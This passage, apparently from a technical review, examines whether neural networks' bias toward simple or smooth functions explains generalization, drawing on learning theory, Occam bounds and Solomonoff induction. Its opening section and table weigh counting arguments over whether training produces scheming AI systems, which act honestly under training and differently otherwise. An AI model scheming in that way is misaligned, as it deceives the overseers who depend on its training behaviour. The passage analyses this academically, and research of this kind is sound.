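Belrose and Pope object to the simplicity argument on the grounds that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, it just means "likely". They also argue that neural networks' known preference for low-frequency functions is evidence against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

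This last point depends on how smoothness is measured. A system that behaves differently only on very rare inputs can have extremely low average sensitivity, as the palindrome function does. It may still be improbable because its parameters must specify which inputs trigger the change.

### What to count

A later forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why such arguments conflict. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. This probability is undefined until one specifies how to choose the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

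A commenter on the post suggested two ways to choose an AI system. One is to draw a goal for AIXI, a theoretical agent based on Solomonoff's prior, from bit strings weighted by length. The commenter expected any particular unusual goal to be very rare. The other is to list every possible weight setting of an enormous transformer and ask what fraction of the superintelligent ones are friendly, which the commenter expected to be extremely small.

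| Argument | What it counts | What gets more weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's counting argument | goals compatible with high reward | nothing | schemers are likely |
| Simplicity argument | descriptions of goals | short descriptions | schemers are likely |
| Parody by Belrose and Pope | input-output functions | nothing | networks overfit, which is false |
| Low-frequency argument by Belrose and Pope | input-output functions | smooth functions | schemers are unlikely |
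| Commenter's AIXI example | programs that encode goals | short programs | any particular unusual goal is rare |
| Commenter's transformer example | weight settings | nothing | friendly systems are rare |

The post's author considered weight settings a more reasonable starting point than AIXI, but replied that the selection process can matter more than the initial proportions. The author argued that only a tiny fraction of all possible genomes for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

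Counting weight settings comes closest to measuring P(f), but the result depends on how computers store the weights. If every 32-bit floating-point number counts equally, about half of the weights have a magnitude above 1, and some are close to 10^38. A wide network's usual starting weights are mostly far below 1 in magnitude, so the two priors can be very different. The count should also include only settings that perform well in training, and SGD does not choose among those exactly at random.

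P(f) cannot settle the dispute if f covers only the inputs used in training and testing. By assumption, a successful schemer behaves like an honest system on those inputs, so both compute the same f and P(f) is the sum of their probabilities. Extending f to situations in which the schemer would act differently could separate them, but researchers would have to specify those situations and estimate the volume for each kind of system. The accuracy of existing volume estimates is unknown.

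## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization, 2025 and 2026

A preference for simple functions would make trained networks accurate on new data only if the function behind the data is also simple in the same sense. Some researchers consider this a safe assumption because real data are full of structure. Others object that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to its accuracy on new data, and that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe functions.

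### A flexible model with a mild preference

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that networks generalize for the same reason other flexible models do. A common way to avoid overfitting is to rule functions out, for example by fitting a straight line instead of a high-degree polynomial. Wilson prefers a soft inductive bias, which allows every function but favours some over others that fit equally well.

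Wilson's main example is a polynomial Σ w_j x^j with the penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it belongs to x and 32,768 if it belongs to x^15. The model therefore fits a line if the points lie on one, and uses higher powers only if they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 on three problems of varying complexity. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training set size. With degree 150, it fitted structured data reasonably well but could also fit pure noise perfectly, much like the image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and also generalize on real data.

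A soft preference for simple functions helps only if it suits the data. Wilson relies on Goldblum and colleagues, who argued that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the bias in the prior would help explain why networks generalize if it matches the simplicity of structured data.

The claim about data is plausible, since people compress images and text every day. The claim about networks is weaker, since random networks of the usual kinds favour smooth functions, as does the penalized polynomial. Data must therefore be simple in the sense that the network favours, and parity shows that being compressible is not enough.

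### Small classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues question the inference that a simple function is likely to be right. Classical learning theory proves that small classes of functions generalize reliably, whereas the new explanations rely on the simplicity of individual functions.

Sixteen Boolean functions of seven bits are constant, copy one bit or negate one bit. If one of these 16 fits 100 random examples, then with 95 percent confidence its error is at most (ln 16 + ln 20)/100, or 5.8 percent. Now take a random 128-bit string, with one bit for each possible input, and flip the outputs of all 16 functions wherever the string has a 1. Almost certainly, none of the new functions has a short program, but the guarantee is the same because it depends on the number of functions, not their simplicity.

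Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend a preference for short programs, prove a general version of this. Flipping the outputs of every function in a class according to any fixed pattern does not change the class's VC dimension, the standard measure of capacity for two-class problems. The online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point about a set of mostly very long programs, where the bound holds because the set is small.

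Conversely, a class can have a short description and still be too flexible. The functions sin(αx) have one parameter, but adjusting α can produce any pattern of signs on arbitrarily many well-placed points.

The classical guarantee limits the gap between training and test error, but it does not ensure that any function in the class will fit the data. As Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024), smaller classes have better guarantees, but we need prior knowledge to avoid choosing one that is too small. This reasoning does not assume that the world is simple.

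The new explanations rest on an assumption of that kind. They start from a property of individual functions, such as smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, which they call simplicity. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, this name makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor. The property also depends on the choice of language. For example, one of the 16 scrambled functions has a very short program in a programming language with a built-in command for it. The invariance theorem does not rule this out for tables as short as 128 bits.

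### Whether PAC-Bayes bounds fill the gap

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds seem to provide the missing theorem, since they apply to individual functions and tighten as the function's prior probability rises. Wilson thinks they explain precisely how large networks are simple, and cites a 2022 bound that guarantees at most 16.6 percent error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and whether they are depends on the learning problem. The argument for the 2022 bound relies on the structure in real datasets, which is the assumption that needs support.

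This is correct, but small classes have a similar limitation, because their guarantee is useful only if one of their functions fits the data. The main difference is that with a small class one knows before training how close training and test error will be, while with a prior over all functions one finds out only afterward. Sterkenburg and colleagues also count structural risk minimization as part of the classical theory. This method divides a large class into nested or separate subclasses and penalizes functions from the more flexible ones. In a footnote, they describe Wilson's bound as essentially a case of this method. The old and new theories are therefore more alike than their main argument suggests, although neither justifies the choice of language.

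Noisy labels cause a further problem for explanations based on simple interpolators. If a random 10 percent of labels are wrong, even the best possible function disagrees with 10 percent of new labels. An interpolator is also not simple, because it has to reproduce the errors in the training set, which contain about 4,690 bits of information for 10,000 two-class examples. A prior that favours a short rule with a list of exceptions would still give an informative error bound of about 28 percent, but only the rule is simple, not the full function that fits the data.

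### An exchange about Occam algorithms

Ard Louis, one of the researchers who worked on the prior, has responded to an earlier version of this criticism. In 1987, Blumer and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn efficiently if it always finds a sufficiently short hypothesis that fits the data. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, countered with a similar theorem for an algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. The proof uses the number of hypotheses, not their complexity.

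Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no maximum complexity, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long, but there is a minimum. A learner can therefore start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until the target is included, without knowing anything else about the target. They call this a practical advantage and agree with Herrmann that it gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. In principle, the same method would work with any other ordering that has a first element.

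The choice of ordering can still greatly change the number of examples needed. Under the standard bound, learning a target to within 10 percent error takes about 720 examples if its description is 100 bits long, but about 69,000 in a language where the same target's description is 10,000 bits long. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this dependence as unavoidable, since how easily a class of functions can be learned also depends on how the functions are represented.

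### Where the simplicity might come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption but endorse none. One is to treat simplicity as a basic principle of reasoning. The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong an assumption about the world to explain much. Citing the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be circular, because that success is what needs explaining.

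Another possibility is that people make the data simple through the way they classify things, collect examples and assemble datasets, even if nobody puts in specific patterns by hand. This explains curated image collections better than text from the internet, where collectors mostly take what they find.

A more modest approach is to justify the bias separately in each domain. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* finds that the best activation function varies between tasks, which also supports this approach. The drawback is that simplicity is no longer a general principle, so researchers have to find out which bias works in each domain.

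The local approach is the best-supported explanation of the success networks have already had. The estimates of P(S) showed that a network's prior gives the true labels of MNIST a far higher probability than random ones, and one can check this without assuming anything about the world as a whole. But the local approach gives little reason to expect success on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Approximating Solomonoff's predictor

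Solomonoff's prior seems to offer a more general standard of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues noted that their networks resemble it because both allow every hypothesis but are exponentially biased toward simpler ones. In a chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg replies that the comparison adds little, because any computable predictor can count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor.

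A runnable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor must limit the computation, for example by capping the number of steps. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal computer that runs that predictor within the limit and all other programs only after it. Even a predictor that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen would then be an approximation of Solomonoff's. One can also turn any probability distribution into a code, so every learner favors "simple" outcomes under some code.

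No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 by constructing, for any given predictor, a sequence that it never learns. Each bit in the sequence is one to which the predictor, having seen the earlier bits, gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor's probabilities are. This result applies to any learner that a computer can run, including any neural network.

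Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for short programs is the reason Solomonoff's predictor works. With enough data, the predictor converges on any computable pattern because it gives every computable predictor some weight. Other positive weights would also lead to convergence, though they could require much more data.

These objections do not undermine the counting experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a fixed complexity measure, and the frequent functions could have turned out to be complex by that measure. Sterkenburg grants that the match between a network's prior and a popular compression method is interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating it as evidence of a universal kind of simplicity.

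### Functions on 19 numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language, but argue that one can still justify preferring short programs. They begin with a function f that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the task is to predict f(0).

There are 19^16, or about 3 × 10^20, functions that fit, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But another function also fits:

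f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19),

and it gives 9.

One might object that f₂ is a cubic, and that cubics are too flexible to trust after three observations. Of the 130,321 functions of degree at most three, 19 fit the data, one for each of the 19 possible values of f(0). Only 361 functions have the form ax + b, and f₁ is the only one of these that fits.

However, f₂ also belongs to the class of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and is the only one of them that fits. If the labels were random, each class would have the same 1 in 19 chance of containing a function that fits. The two classes are also equally bad at representing each other's functions, since no function in one agrees with a function in the other on more than three of the 19 inputs. Classical theory gives a reason to choose a small class, but no reason to choose one of these two over the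 other.

A learner could have started with the second class, which looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the observations. Low degree is not a reliable guide to simplicity either. Rounding a number down to the nearest multiple of ten is easy to describe, but writing that function as a polynomial modulo 19 takes degree 18, the highest that any function here can need.

### Why experience cannot settle the matter

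Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of functions like f₁ doesn't by itself justify preferring f₁, because choosing a bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. Even if someone reveals the complete function for each earlier problem, all 19^19 functions remain possible for the next one, and equal numbers of possible histories lead to each.

The same difficulty arises in evolution. In a hypothetical infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the right function is f₁, the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and all functions are equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will give the right output for a new input on the fourth day. Selection leads to generalization only if some functions were more common than others in the initial population. In nature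 some probably were, since molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complex ones.

This objection also applies to Goldblum and colleagues' claim that real data have low complexity. Even if every dataset so far has been compressible, expecting the next one to be compressible too requires a bias that cannot come from the datasets. The same is true of every empirical generalization, so the objection is more about what ultimately justifies learning than about what explains any particular result.

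### Short programs, given what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure program length relative to all the information a learner already has. One could specify the text of *Hamlet* with the entire play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just its title if the reader knows the play. The more information the learner has, the shorter the program. A learner with built-in arithmetic needs almost no bits to specify f₁. Specifying f₂ by the formula above also requires identifying which three of the 19 numbers to use, which takes about ten bits. A prior that halves the probability for each additional bit would make f₂ about a thousand times less probable than f₁.

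Their main theorem compares a Solomonoff predictor M, which has access to the information q, with any rival predictor whose code is p. For every data sequence x,

L(M, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

L is the total number of bits a predictor would need to encode x using its predicted probabilities, so lower is better. I(p : x | q) is the number of bits M would save if it could also read p. The constant c depends only on the reference computer.

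This follows because M, if it could read p, could run the rival's code as one of its own programs and do almost as well. M's disadvantage is therefore at most what reading p would have saved, plus the constant. If M can specify the rival with a 100-bit program, the disadvantage is at most about 100 bits, even if x is a million bits long. Another theorem shows that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to produce code with much additional information about x. Outperforming M by a wide margin therefore requires either luck or information that is not in q.

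This result is strong as a comparison with rivals, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions. If x is random, M does badly, as does every rival without advance knowledge of x. The result also does not settle which reference computer to use, which matters because the constant c could be larger than a short dataset. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce this problem by storing interpreters for other languages in q and choosing a reference computer that makes the constants small.

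The theorem also covers only this measure of loss. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which M gets every bit wrong, while always guessing the more common bit would be right at least half the time. Constructing this sequence requires M's predictions. No program can compute them, so the sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, and no practical learner has M's guarantee.

The theorem is not specific to neural networks. To connect it to them, Ebtekar and colleagues cite the research on simplicity bias and a proof that wide networks favour functions that narrow ones can also compute. They say it is not yet known whether this preference extends to all short programs. For fully connected networks with the usual initialization, the results on parity and palindromes show that it does not.

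### Justifying a preference for smoothness

A learner that prefers smooth functions would need a different justification, because the theorem does not limit how much worse it can do than a short program. On long random strings labelled by their parity, for example, its loss would exceed a short program's by about one bit per example, whereas M's total excess loss has a fixed limit.

Evidence that similar inputs usually have the same label would justify a preference for smoothness. One can check this for a given dataset, for example by counting how often an image has the same label as the image most similar to it. The assumption is therefore local, of the kind Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, and it can hold for photographs but fail for tables or arithmetic.

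Smoothness depends on how the inputs are encoded, just as program length depends on the programming language. The parity of a bit string, for example, has maximum sensitivity. If each bit is replaced by the parity of all the bits up to and including it, the last bit of the new string is the parity of the whole original string. A network then only has to copy that bit, and the function's sensitivity falls to 1. Encrypting every photograph in a dataset with the same key has the opposite effect. The program that labels the photographs grows only by the key and the decryption routine, but photographs that differed in a single pixel may now have nothing visibly in common. People usually store photographs as grids of brightness values, which keeps similar pictures close together, so some of the match between networks and image data may come from this choice of encoding.
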